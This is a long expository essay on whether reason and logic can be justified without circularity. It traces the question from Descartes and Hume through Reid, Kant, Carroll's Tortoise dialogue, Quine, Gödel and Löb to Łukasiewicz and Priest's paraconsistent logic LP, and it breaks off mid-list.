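Even if Descartes showed that nobody can doubt what they perceive clearly, it might still be false. He imagines a critic objecting that our firmest convictions may appear false to God or an angel, and so be false absolutely speaking. "Why should we bother about this absolute falsity", he replies, when we do not even suspect it? Here he seems to settle for certainty rather than truth, but in his summary of the *Meditations* he says he has proved that everything we clearly and distinctly perceive is true.

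Ragland and Fulmer, in *The Fourth Meditation and Cartesian Circles*, argue that how circular Descartes's reasoning is depends on his aim. If he accepts that reason is untrustworthy until proven reliable, he is in trouble, because nothing he says in its favour can count. If he only wants to remove a particular ground for doubt, he may use reason to do it, just as a defendant may answer a charge without first proving that he is honest. They also point out that Descartes could not remove the doubt without arguing for the rule, since a deceiving God is by definition one who makes the rule false.

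### Knowing before knowing that one knows

James Van Cleve defended a bolder reply to Arnauld in 1979. *Alston on Iterative Foundationalism and Cartesian Epistemology* (1992) explains that, on Van Cleve's view, clear and distinct perception is at first only a source of justification. Descartes is justified in believing something because he perceives it clearly, and he doesn't yet need any belief about clear perception. Once he has proved the rule, he can also give it as a reason. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification*, describes this as the difference between satisfying a principle about justification and discharging it. A belief satisfies the principle by meeting its conditions, but discharging it takes more. A child who sees a dog knows there is a dog without having wondered whether her eyes are reliable. Boghossian's reasoner, who uses modus ponens without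 the concept of validity, is in a similar position.

This answers Arnauld, because it denies that certainty about the rule has to come first. But it works only if clear perception is a source of justification, and a mystic could defend his visions in the same way. William Alston later took up this difficulty in his account of what he called epistemic circularity. The proof also wouldn't persuade a reader who seriously suspects that his nature deceives him, because he has no reason to trust it once he stops attending to it.

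### Hume: reason applied to itself

David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), did not need a deceiving God. He starts from the ordinary fact that people make mistakes. He grants that the rules of mathematics and other demonstrative sciences are "certain and infallible", but we may still misapply them. His argument runs:

1. After any proof, we should ask how often our reasoning has gone wrong before. So we are never entitled to more than a high probability.
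2. Our estimate of our own reliability is another judgement that may be mistaken, so we should lower our confidence again.
3. This correction is also a fallible judgement, so we should correct it too, and so on without end.
4. Each correction takes something away, and nothing finite can survive endless reduction. In the end we have no confidence in anything.

Hume supports step 1 with the example of a merchant's accounts. Nobody is certain of the total of a very long account. But a long sum consists of single additions, and if each were certain, the total would be certain too. So we are not entirely certain even of a single addition. For example, a clerk who gets one addition in a thousand wrong has about a 37% chance of doing a thousand without a mistake.

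Step 4 is a mathematical mistake. If I am 90% confident and lose ten points, then five, then two and a half, and so on forever, I lose twenty points in all and remain 70% confident. Step 2 assumes that corrections always lower our confidence, but a person who is unsure how reliable she is may be underrating her reliability. Hume himself describes a mathematician who grows more confident each time he runs over a proof, and more confident still when his friends approve it. David Stove thought Hume's argument one of the worst ever to fool a man of genius. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* calls Stove's verdict extreme but not untypical.

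What survives these objections is the circularity problem, since we can check our reasoning only by reasoning.

Hume does not expect his argument to stop anyone from believing things. Nature, he says, has determined us "to judge as well as to breathe and feel". After one or two corrections, he explains, the thought becomes forced and unnatural, so it has little effect on what we believe. He takes this as evidence for his theory that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. If belief were only reasoning, he thinks, the argument would have destroyed it.

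### Does the sceptic refute himself?

Some of Hume's contemporaries had a quicker reply to sceptics. They argued that if the sceptic's arguments are strong, reason must have some authority, because the arguments use reasoning, and if they are weak, they cannot undermine reason. Aristotle similarly remarked that his opponent listens to reason while disowning it.

Hume rejects this answer. He compares the sceptic to a rebel who holds the ruler's own licence, because the sceptic must at first rely on the authority of reason to argue against it. The argument then reduces the authority of reason, and with it its own authority, until neither has any left. Like someone who supposes a claim in order to show that it leads to trouble, the sceptic need not still accept that reason is reliable at the end. So his use of reason doesn't show that reason is reliable, although, as Boghossian argued, he cannot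 end up with a justified belief that it is unreliable.

Hume therefore doubts our ability to apply the laws of logic reliably, not the laws themselves. He also thinks there is nobody to persuade, because no one has ever sincerely and constantly been a total sceptic. But he does not justify our reliance on reason, because being unable to give up a belief does not support it.

### Reid: the honest man and the faculties from one shop

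Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, agreed that reason cannot defend reason. Reid says that if a man's honesty is in question, it would be ridiculous to ask him whether he is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that he would say yes whether or not he was honest, so his answer is useless. Reid thought Descartes had made this mistake by using reason to defend reason.

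The comparison is a little unfair. A liar who talks for long enough may contradict himself, and reason could likewise have discredited itself by leading us from evident premises to contradictions. Frankfurt reads Descartes as showing that it does not. Consistency proves little, since a careful liar can be consistent, but a consistent witness has still done better than one who contradicts himself. The test also assumes the principle of non-contradiction, because otherwise a contradiction would not count against anyone.

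Reid thinks the mind does not need to vouch for itself. All reasoning starts from first principles, which people believe as soon as they understand them. In *Judgment*, one of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he calls some of these beliefs judgements of nature, such as our belief in what we clearly see or remember. He argues that we do not learn to trust our senses, because the human race would have died out before it could. A sceptic may persuade himself in general that he has no reason to believe his senses, but he still believes them in every particular case that concerns him.

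Reid's first principles include the reliability of our natural faculties, laws of logic, such as that no proposition is both true and false, and even the maxim that reasoning in a circle proves nothing. He says anyone who understands "the sun is bigger than the earth" also understands its denial, but cannot judge both to be true at the same time. Lear reads Aristotle's claim about belief in much the same way.

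These principles are basic in the sense of the first section, and we do not choose them as assumptions. Reid also thinks we can argue about whether something is a first principle, even though we cannot prove the principle itself. He says the signs of a first principle include that people of all times and nations agree on it, that denying it is absurd as well as false, and that we cannot conduct our lives without it.

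Reid also argues against philosophers who trust reason but want proof that the senses are reliable. In his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he asks why he should believe reason more than perception when both came "out of the same shop". If their maker gave him one faulty faculty, the other may be faulty too. So it is inconsistent to rely on reason without proof while demanding proof for perception.

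Reid's argument that reason and the senses came from the same shop is a good one against a philosopher who uses reason to vouch for the senses, as Descartes does. A critic may answer that one shop can sell both good and bad products, and that Descartes had caught his senses in errors he never found in the clear perceptions of the intellect. But we discover most errors of the senses by using the senses again, as when we walk up to a tower that looked round from a distance and see that it is square. The argument does not work against Hume's section, which gives reason no privilege over the senses, because someone can consistently distrust both.

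Reid thus holds that we are entitled to rely on first principles without first justifying them. His evidence that they are true is that we are built to believe them, but this is evidence only if our faculties are reliable. He does not try to persuade a complete sceptic, because any argument would rely on the faculties that the sceptic rejects.

### Kant: what experience requires

Immanuel Kant thought Reid had missed the point of Hume's problem. In a passage of the *Prolegomena* (1783) that *The Philosophy of Common Sense* discusses, Kant complains that an appeal to common sense lets any empty talker hold his own against a penetrating thinker. Reid's signs for recognizing a first principle give some protection against this, but they do not explain why a belief we all share should be true.

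The problem that Kant had in mind was about causes. Hume had asked what entitles us to believe that every event has a cause. Logic does not, because there is no contradiction in an event without one. Experience does not, because it shows us what happens and not what must happen. Kant replied in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787) that we could not have experience of events at all unless the principle held. By "experience" he means knowledge of objects, which is more than a stream of sensations. His main argument compares looking at a house with watching a ship drift downstream:

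1. My perceptions come one after another in both cases. I see the roof of the house and then the ground floor, and I see the ship upstream and then downstream.
2. I take the order to belong to the ship but not to the house. I could have looked at the ground floor first, but I could not have seen the ship downstream first.
3. Perceptions that merely follow one another do not show me this difference, and I cannot perceive time itself in order to read off when each thing happened.
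4. I can draw the distinction only if I take the ship's later position to follow from what came before according to a rule, which is to say that it has a cause.
5. We do experience events as distinct from mere changes in our perceptions.
6. So every event that we can experience has a cause.

Critics have questioned step 4 in particular. Given that the ship was drifting downstream, perhaps I could not have seen its positions in another order, but it doesn't follow that it had to drift downstream.

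Arguments of this kind are now called transcendental arguments. They have the form: experience (or thought) is possible only if X; we have experience; so X. They differ from Reid's appeal to common sense because they are meant to show what a principle makes possible, and from Descartes's proof because they do not rely on God to guarantee the principle.

Kant noticed something circular about his own proofs. Late in the *Critique* he remarks that the principle of causation is peculiar because it makes possible the very experience from which we prove it. The proof isn't premise-circular, since its premise is that we experience events, not that they have causes. But anyone in a position to use that premise already relies on the principle.

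### What Kant concedes

Kant argues that we can know in advance that objects conform to a principle because we could not experience them otherwise. This knowledge therefore extends only to objects as we can experience them, which Kant calls appearances. He contrasts these with things as they are in themselves, and holds that we cannot know whether the principle is true of them. Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that a transcendental argument may show only that we must *believe* the principle, whether or not it is true.

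Whether Kant can persuade a sceptic depends on whether the sceptic grants the premise. Someone who admits only a succession of perceptions can refuse step 5. In the 1787 edition Kant added an argument against Descartes that assumes less. Descartes is certain that he exists, and he is aware that his experiences come in a particular order in time. Kant argues that Descartes could not be aware of this order without perceiving something that lasts, and that this thing must be outside him. If the argument works, Descartes cannot be sure of his own history and still doubt that an external world exists.

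Kant does not argue in this way for the laws of logic. He treats non-contradiction as a condition that any judgement must meet, whatever its subject. A judgement that contradicts itself is false, though one that does not may also be false. He says we can think about things in themselves as long as we do not contradict ourselves, so he does not limit the principle to appearances as he does the principle of causation. A transcendental argument for modus ponens would be circular, because it would use modus ponens to reach its conclusion.

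## Carroll, Gödel and Quine: rules, conventions and systems that certify themselves (1895 to 1955)

Anyone who argues for modus ponens, whether by Kant's method or another, seems to use the rule without stating it. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who taught mathematics at Oxford as Charles Dodgson, published a short dialogue in 1895 that shows why adding the rule as another premise does not repair the argument.

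### The Tortoise's request

As Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* opens, Achilles has just overtaken the Tortoise, although an ancient argument was supposed to prove that he never could, because he had infinitely many distances to cover. The Tortoise offers him another race-course. Most people think they can finish it in two or three steps, but it has infinitely many, each longer than the one before. The course is a piece of reasoning from the first proposition of Euclid's geometry:

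- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles is sure that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then imagines two readers who do not accept Z. One accepts that if A and B are true, Z must be true, but does not accept A and B. The other accepts A and B but not this conditional. Achilles agrees that neither is yet logically required to accept Z. The Tortoise asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and to force him, logically, to accept Z.

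Achilles asks him to accept the missing statement, and writes it in his notebook:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C. Achilles says that he must now accept Z, because it follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise remarks that this is another "if" statement, which someone might fail to see, so Achilles writes it down too:

- D: If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

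The Tortoise accepts D too, but still does not accept Z. Achilles exclaims that logic would now take the Tortoise by the throat and force him to. The Tortoise replies that whatever logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, so they add E, the claim that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Some months later the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

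### Why another premise never helps

The Tortoise never rejects anything that Achilles writes down. He accepts every premise and never draws the conclusion. Using the symbols from the first section, where ⊢ stands for "therefore", the notebook contains these arguments:

- A, B ⊢ Z
- A, B, (A ∧ B) → Z ⊢ Z
- A, B, (A ∧ B) → Z, (A ∧ B ∧ ((A ∧ B) → Z)) → Z ⊢ Z

Each time, Achilles turns the last "therefore" into an "if … then" and adds it to the premises. This gives the Tortoise more to reason from, but he still has to infer Z from the longer list himself.

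Unlike the palm reader's argument, Euclid's doesn't need another premise, because Z already follows from A and B. This means C is true whatever the triangle is like, so adding it gives no information about the triangle.

Achilles makes his mistake before he opens the notebook, when he agrees that a reader who accepts A and B is not logically required to accept Z until he also accepts C. If A and B are true, then Z is true, whether or not anyone has accepted C. Achilles could have replied that the Tortoise's beliefs already committed him to Z. That would not have persuaded the Tortoise, who could still ask why Z follows, as Ben asked Ana, but Achilles would not have promised to supply a premise for every step.

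Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, use machines as an example. An old mechanical calculator adds by the movement of its parts, without storing any statement of the rules of addition. A modern computer does store the rules of its programs, but it can apply them only because its hardware works by other rules that it does not store. If engineers stored the hardware's rules too, the computer would need something else to apply them.

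Nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that philosophers have discussed it for more than 120 years without agreeing on a solution, and that many scholars doubt he had a specific purpose in writing it. In an influential response from the 1940s, Gilbert Ryle held that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, like knowing how to swim, rather than believing a statement.

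We can avoid the regress without going as far as Ryle. A person can still know that modus ponens is valid, as logicians do, as long as she doesn't need this knowledge as a premise before she can take the step. Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, defends the view that our knowledge of the basic principles can be knowledge of statements.

The dialogue shows that no argument can persuade someone who accepts premises but never infers anything from them. It gives no reason to think that any law of logic is false. The regress is a good reason to reject the demand that anyone who uses a rule must first have a justified premise stating that the rule is valid, but it does not show that the rules need no justification. Suppose a man regularly reasons from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" to "it rained". His rule is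 bad, because a burst pipe also wets the street. If he wrote it down as a premise, he would start the same regress as Achilles, so the regress cannot be what makes modus ponens a better rule than his.

### Making logic true by decree

In the 1930s many philosophers believed that the truths of logic and mathematics hold by convention, and Rudolf Carnap developed the idea in detail. On this view, modus ponens is a good rule because we made it one. Nobody asks for evidence that a bishop in chess moves diagonally, since the players settled that. If we likewise settled how to use "if" and "not", and the laws of logic follow from our decision, they would need no proof, and the circularity problem would disappear.

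The American philosopher W. V. Quine examined this idea in *Truth by Convention* (1936), beginning with definitions, the most familiar conventions. The definition of "kilometre" lets us restate the truth that Kibo, the summit of Kilimanjaro, is over five thousand metres high as the truth that it is over five kilometres high. But we could learn nothing about Kibo from the definition alone. Definitions only let us rewrite truths we already have, so they cannot be the source of logic.

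Quine therefore builds a stronger version. He asks us to treat "if" and "not" as meaningless marks and then decree which sentences containing them are true. If anyone objects to a decree, we can answer that he uses the word differently. We cannot go through the sentences one by one, because there are infinitely many truths of logic, so the decrees have to be general. Three are enough for "if" and "not":

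- (I) Every statement of the form (P → Q) → ((Q → R) → (P → R)) is true.
- (II) Whenever P and P → Q are true, Q is true.
- (III) Every statement of the form P → (¬P → Q) is true, and so is every statement of the form (¬P → P) → P.

Decree (II) is modus ponens. Quine uses these decrees to prove that if time is money then time is money, an instance of the law of identity for statements. Let T be "time is money".

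1. T → (¬T → T), by (III).
2. (¬T → T) → T, by (III).
3. [T → (¬T → T)] → [((¬T → T) → T) → (T → T)], by (I).
4. ((¬T → T) → T) → (T → T), from 1 and 3 by (II).
5. T → T, from 2 and 4 by (II).

A critic might object that we are not free to decree whatever we like, since we must not decree both a statement and its denial to be true. Quine answers that we could decree both, and it would only mean that "¬" did not stand for denial. On this view, the law of non-contradiction states a condition that a mark must meet to mean "not", rather than a limit on what we can decree.

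### Quine's objection

The trouble starts when we apply the decrees. Decree (II) is about all statements and does not mention line 4. To get line 4 from it, we have to reason as follows:

- Whatever statements x, y and z may be, if x and z are true, and z is the statement "x → y", then y is true.
- Lines 1 and 3 are true, and line 3 is the statement "line 1 → line 4".
- So line 4 is true.

This takes universal instantiation, to get from "whatever statements" to these particular lines, and modus ponens, to draw the conclusion. But the decrees were supposed to be the source of these rules. If we say that (II) permits the step, applying (II) to this new reasoning takes another step of the same kind. Quine, citing Carroll, says the difficulty is that "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

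Quine's regress differs slightly from Carroll's because it involves applying general principles to particular cases. The statements that the Tortoise collects are all about one argument, so nobody in Carroll's dialogue has to do this. Besson notes the same difference between Carroll's regress and some more recent arguments that resemble Quine's. Quine adds that his regress would not arise if we could decree the truths of logic one at a time.

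Quine also describes the difficulty in terms of meaning. The decrees are supposed to give meaning to "if", "not" and "every", but we need these words to state the decrees, so anyone who could understand the decrees would already know what the words mean.

The best reply is that people can adopt conventions through behaviour, without stating them first. Children speak grammatically long before they read a grammar book, and perhaps our ancestors followed (I) to (III) before any logician wrote them down. Quine agrees that this is close to what happens, but he thinks it leaves very little of the original claim. When we agree that "Cambridge" will mean the English city unless we say otherwise, our agreement explains why we later use the word that way. If people never made such an agreement and simply reasoned in a certain way, it is not clear what calling logic a convention adds to saying that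 they firmly accept it. Quine worries that "convention" becomes an "idle label".

Quine also finds that the method proves too much. We could decree that nothing is later than itself, go on to decree the principles of physics, and change any decree that an observation made inconvenient. So being able to set logic up by decree does not distinguish it from physics. He thinks the difference is in our behaviour, since we would give up the truths of logic last, if at all.

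The objection works against anyone who thinks that all of logic comes from conventions that people first state and then apply. It does not refute the more modest idea, later developed by defenders of rule-circular proofs, that our use of "if" gives the word its meaning and so makes modus ponens a correct rule. Quine had not yet rejected Carnap's whole approach, and Frost-Arnold (2011) argues that the 1936 paper was not a radical break with him.

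### Gödel: a consistent system cannot prove that it is consistent

Quine's decrees make up a small formal system, a set of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every step of a proof. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to secure all of mathematics by using only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols to show that its formal systems are consistent. A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation in it.

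An inconsistent system is useless, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. We can show this with Quine's decrees. Suppose we have derived both P and ¬P, and let Q be any statement. Decree (III) gives P → (¬P → Q). Modus ponens with P gives ¬P → Q, and modus ponens with ¬P then gives Q.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Hilbert could not get what he wanted in the form he hoped for. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers, which a system for arithmetic can express. Write Prov(P) for the arithmetical statement that some number is the code of a proof of P. The system's consistency then becomes Con, which is short for ¬Prov(0 = 1). The standard axioms for the whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, form a system of this kind. The argument runs:

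1. Gödel constructs a statement G for which the system proves G ↔ ¬Prov(G). In other words, G is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof in the system.
2. Suppose that the system proves G. Checking a given proof is routine arithmetic, so the system also proves Prov(G). By step 1 it then proves ¬G, so it is inconsistent.
3. So if the system is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside the system, which therefore proves Con → G.
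5. If the system proved Con, it would prove G by modus ponens, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent system of this kind, with axioms a machine can recognise and enough arithmetic, does not prove Con. An inconsistent system proves Con because it proves every statement. So if a mathematician derived Con inside a system of this kind, the derivation would show that the system is inconsistent. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of this theorem and of a closely related one by the logician Martin Löb.

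### Löb: when a system can vouch for its own proofs

Someone who relies on a system believes not only that it is consistent but also that whatever it proves is true. For each statement P, this gives a principle Prov(P) → P, or "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem, from *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), implies that the system proves this principle only for statements it already proves.

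One direction is trivial, since if the system proves P, it also proves that P holds if anything else does. The other direction follows from Gödel's theorem:

1. Suppose that the system proves Prov(P) → P but does not prove P.
2. Add ¬P as a new axiom. The enlarged system is consistent, because otherwise the original one would have proved P.
3. The enlarged system proves ¬P and Prov(P) → P, so it proves ¬Prov(P).
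4. But to say that the original system does not prove P amounts to saying that the enlarged system is consistent. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

For example, Peano arithmetic proves "if 2 + 2 = 4 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 4" because it proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers always reach zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic, and Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. By Löb's result, Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove even "if Goodstein's theorem is provable, then it is true". If P is 0 = 1, Löb's result implies Gödel's theorem, since Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 expresses the system's consistency.

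Henkin's problem was about a statement H that is equivalent to its own provability. The system proves H, although one might expect it to leave H undecided. Because H and Prov(H) are equivalent, the system proves Prov(H) → H, and so by Löb's theorem it proves H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds that Löb credited the general theorem to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

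### What follows for self-certification

People who accept the axioms of Peano arithmetic normally also believe that the axioms are consistent, which the axioms themselves do not prove. They can add the consistency statement, Con, as a further axiom, but the new system does not prove its own consistency either. However often they repeat this step, they never reach a system that does.

Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would do little to reassure a doubter, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency. Reid made the same point about asking a man whether he is honest. Hilbert's hope was more reasonable, because he wanted to prove powerful mathematics consistent using only a small, uncontroversial part of it. Gödel's theorem rules this out too if the system contains that part, because the system can prove anything the part can.

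Pistone (2017), in *Polymorphism and the obstinate circularity of second order logic*, describes two cases in which logicians were wrong about the soundness of their own systems. Gottlob Frege offered a proof that every expression in his system has exactly one meaning, which implies that the system is consistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction in it. In 1971 Per Martin-Löf gave a proof that also implied the consistency of a new system, and Jean-Yves Girard found a contradiction in that system the same year. Pistone traces Martin-Löf's failure to a rule-circular argument, since he had defended a rule by using a similar rule in the proof. Even an expert can therefore produce a persuasive rule-circular argument for an unsound system, though this does not show that every such argument is worthless.

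Gödel's theorem is only about what we can derive in a particular system. According to the encyclopedia, we can prove many theories consistent by arguments that mathematicians find conclusive. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond the ordinary kind. Someone who doubts Peano arithmetic may also doubt Gentzen's principle, but Gödel's theorem does not make the doubt reasonable.

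The theorem also doesn't apply to the basic laws of logic on their own, because they contain no arithmetic. We can show that Quine's decrees for "if" and "not" are consistent by checking that (I) and (III) hold whatever the truth values of their component statements, and that (II) never leads from truths to a falsehood. A statement and its negation therefore can't both follow from the decrees. This argument is rule-circular because it uses modus ponens, but the circularity doesn't depend on the theorem.

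The theorem also does not show that the human mind is superior to every machine, although the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that it does. Lucas thought we can see that G is true even though the machine cannot prove it. But we know that G is true only if we know that the machine's system is consistent, and it is implausible that people can always tell whether a system is consistent.

A more technical question is whether Con expresses consistency in the right way. J. Barkley Rosser proposed counting a proof only if no proof with a smaller code number establishes the opposite. In a consistent system, this doesn't change which statements are provable, yet the system can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof of this kind. That gives little reassurance, because the definition itself disqualifies any proof of 0 = 1.

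Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, raises a more serious challenge. For each particular number, Peano arithmetic can prove that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Con is a single statement about all numbers, and Artemov argues that it is stronger than what Hilbert meant by consistency, because Peano arithmetic cannot restrict "all" to the ordinary whole numbers. Some unintended interpretations of the axioms also include infinitely large numbers, which cannot code real proofs. Artemov describes a method that constructs the proof for each particular number, and he proves in Peano arithmetic that the method always works. He concludes that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in Hilbert's sense, but he does not dispute Gödel's mathematics. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) likewise separates the particular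 statements from the general one, which Peano arithmetic still cannot prove.

Even if Artemov is right about Hilbert, a person who doubts Peano arithmetic gains little. The final check establishes that each particular statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, and only someone who trusts those proofs will believe the statements because of it. Artemov partly anticipates this. He considers the objection that an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency, and replies that the argument must first convince us as ordinary mathematics and that we formalise it only to check that it uses no outside assumptions. If so, our confidence comes from the ordinary argument and not from the system's proof of its own consistency.

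In the 1950s, Gödel worked on an argument that his theorem also counted against the view that mathematics is convention. Conventions should not settle matters of fact, but an inconsistent set of them would imply every factual claim, true or false. So before we call our conventions empty of fact, we need to know that they are consistent, and proving this for arithmetic takes more mathematics than the conventions provide. A conventionalist can reply that the conventions only need to be consistent, not to be proved consistent. That may save the conventionalist account of why mathematics is true, but it leaves open how we are justified in relying on it.

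### Quine's web of belief

By 1951 Quine had come to doubt the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements, on which conventionalism depended. Philosophers called a statement "analytic" if it is true because of what its words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and "synthetic" if its truth also depends on the world. Quine (1951) argues in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that nobody has drawn this line satisfactorily. He agrees that truth in general depends on both language and fact, but denies that we can divide the truth of a single statement into these two components.

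Quine also rejects the idea that experience confirms or refutes statements one at a time. They face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Suppose a chemist predicts that a liquid will boil at 80 degrees, and it does not. She may give up her theory of the liquid, or she may decide that the thermometer was faulty, the sample was impure, or she misread the scale. Her prediction depended both on the theory and on the assumption that none of these things had gone wrong, so she cannot tell from its failure alone which to give up.

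Quine compares our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. Beliefs about brick houses on Elm Street are near the edge, because certain experiences would lead us to give up those beliefs rather than others. Physics is further in, and logic and mathematics are further in still. When experience conflicts with the system, we have to change something, but we have a wide choice about what. We usually prefer to disturb as little as possible and to keep the whole simple. The laws of logic connect the other statements, but Quine regards them as statements in the same system, which we may also change.

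Quine concludes that we can keep any statement, whatever happens, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, for instance by claiming that we were hallucinating. He also concludes that "no statement is immune to revision". Some physicists and philosophers had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine sees no difference in principle between this and the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's. In 1936 he had still included the truths of logic among the statements that "we will not surrender at all".

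On this new account, we are justified in accepting the laws of logic, as we are in accepting physics, because they belong to a system that predicts experience well. The account also explains why logic seems so certain without appealing to definition or special insight. Changing a law of logic would force changes almost everywhere else in the system, so we have a strong reason to look for some other change first.

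The circularity problem comes back when we ask how observations test the system. An observation conflicts with a theory only if the theory implies something incompatible with it. The chemist needs something like modus ponens to derive her prediction and something like non-contradiction to see that it failed. As Boghossian argued about empirical defences of logic, we need these principles to weigh the evidence for them.

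Quine's own argument of 1936 makes this worse. If the laws of logic are only more statements in the system, then we need rules to get from those statements to the others, and Carroll showed that adding statements will not supply the rules. Devitt and Roberts report that Saul Kripke later used Carroll's dialogue against Quine in this way. They defend a broadly Quinean view by distinguishing the logical principles a person accepts from the rules that govern her reasoning, which she need not represent to herself. This is a good answer to the regress, because such rules need not be statements in the web. But then a person can revise a statement about logic without reasoning differently, and Quine's comparison with Einstein covers only the revision of statements.

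Excluded middle is also an easy example for Quine, because a physicist who gives it up can still say that a failed prediction contradicts her theory. If she gave up non-contradiction entirely, and accepted both the prediction and the observation that refuted it, she would have no reason to change anything in her system. So Quine's account of revision seems to depend on our treating at least some contradictions as unacceptable. This isn't a reason to reject all of them, because a physicist could accept a contradiction in one remote part of her theory and still expect her thermometer to give a single reading.

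## Denying non-contradiction: Łukasiewicz, paraconsistent logic and Priest, from 1910

In classical logic, the standard system since Frege, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a physicist who accepts a contradiction in one remote part of her theory cannot confine it there. In the second half of the twentieth century, logicians developed systems in which this does not happen, and some philosophers now hold that a few contradictions are true. Part of their case against Aristotle goes back to a 1910 article by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, translated into English as *On the Principle of Contradiction in Aristotle* (1971).

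### Łukasiewicz's criticism of Aristotle

Łukasiewicz argues that no two of Aristotle's three versions of non-contradiction mean the same thing, although the versions about things and statements are equivalent if a true statement describes things as they are. The version about beliefs is a psychological law, so it needs support from observations, which nobody had made. He quotes Edmund Husserl, who asked whether the law holds for people delirious with fever, or for animals. He also cites Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same instant. Aristotle could reply, as he did about Heraclitus, that people need not believe what they say. Łukasiewicz answers that a law becomes less probable when it needs extra hypotheses to save it.

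Łukasiewicz thinks that Aristotle's arguments do not prove the other versions of the principle either. The refutation that begins with the word "human being" works at best for the essences of substances, which leaves out accidents such as paleness, and it is only probable that substances exist. Several of Aristotle's other arguments suppose that the principle is false and derive an absurdity. For example, if all contradictions were true of one thing, a warship, a wall and a man would be the same. Łukasiewicz objects that these arguments already assume the principle, because they reject a supposition for leading to a contradiction. He adds that they show only that not every contradiction is true, which someone who denies the principle can accept.

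Aristotle regarded non-contradiction as the principle behind all the other axioms. Łukasiewicz replies with Aristotle's own example of Callias, in which the conclusion follows even if Callias is both a man and not a man. So a syllogism can be valid where non-contradiction fails. Łukasiewicz concludes that only indirect proofs, which refute a supposition by deriving a contradiction from it, need the principle. The law of identity doesn't depend on non-contradiction either, and is simpler, since we can state it without "not" and "and".

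Łukasiewicz also argues against justifications of the principle that do not come from Aristotle's refutation. Self-evidence is a poor test of truth, because people have found false statements evident. Appealing to the structure of the human mind is no better, since the mind also produces hallucinations. The meaning of "not" does not establish the principle either. Suppose "the door is not shut" means that "the door is shut" is false. Both statements could still be true, if "the door is shut" were both true and false. And nobody can check the whole world for contradictions, when even Frege missed the one Russell found in his system.

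Łukasiewicz still recommends the principle as an assumption with practical and ethical value. He calls it our only weapon against error and lies. Without it, a man falsely accused of murder could prove that he did not commit the crime and still not refute a perjurer who testifies that he did, because both statements could be true.

Łukasiewicz's objection to Aristotle also applies to this example. The defendant needs the court to rule out only one particular contradiction, so a judge who thought that some peculiar sentence in mathematics was both true and false could still acquit him. Our need for the principle also isn't evidence that it is true, and Łukasiewicz himself says that the principle has no logical worth.

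### Explosion

The difference between accepting some contradictions and accepting all of them would not matter if one contradiction implied everything else. In classical logic it does. This is the principle of explosion, which follows from Quine's decrees about "if" and also from a more familiar argument:

1. A (premise)
2. ¬A (premise)
3. A ∨ B (from 1, because "A or B" is true if A is)
4. B (from 2 and 3, because ¬A strikes out A)

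Suppose the match is both off and not off. Since the match is off, either the match is off or Paris is in Peru. But the match is not off, so Paris is in Peru. JC Beall, in his introduction to Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb's *The Law of Non-Contradiction* (2004), notes that medieval logicians already knew this argument, which many people credit to the twentieth-century philosopher C. I. Lewis.

Explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails everything, would repair Aristotle's case. He has shown that not everything is true, so it would follow that no contradiction is true. But Aristotle could not have argued this way, because he accepted some syllogisms with inconsistent premises and rejected others. The argument also assumes too much, because the standard derivation of explosion rules out A on the ground that ¬A is true. That step makes sense only if the truth of ¬A excludes the truth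 of A, and someone who thinks both are true has no reason to accept it.

### LP, a logic with three values

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails every statement, fails in it. Most logicians who work on such systems do not believe that any contradiction is true. A hospital database may contain two different birth dates for one patient, for example, and it should not follow that every patient has measles.

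Graham Priest uses a paraconsistent logic because he thinks some contradictions are true. Priest (1979), in *The logic of paradox*, presented the system LP, in which a statement is true only, false only, or both. The rules for "not", "and" and "or" are the familiar ones:

- ¬A is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- A ∧ B is true if A and B are both true, and false if at least one of them is false.
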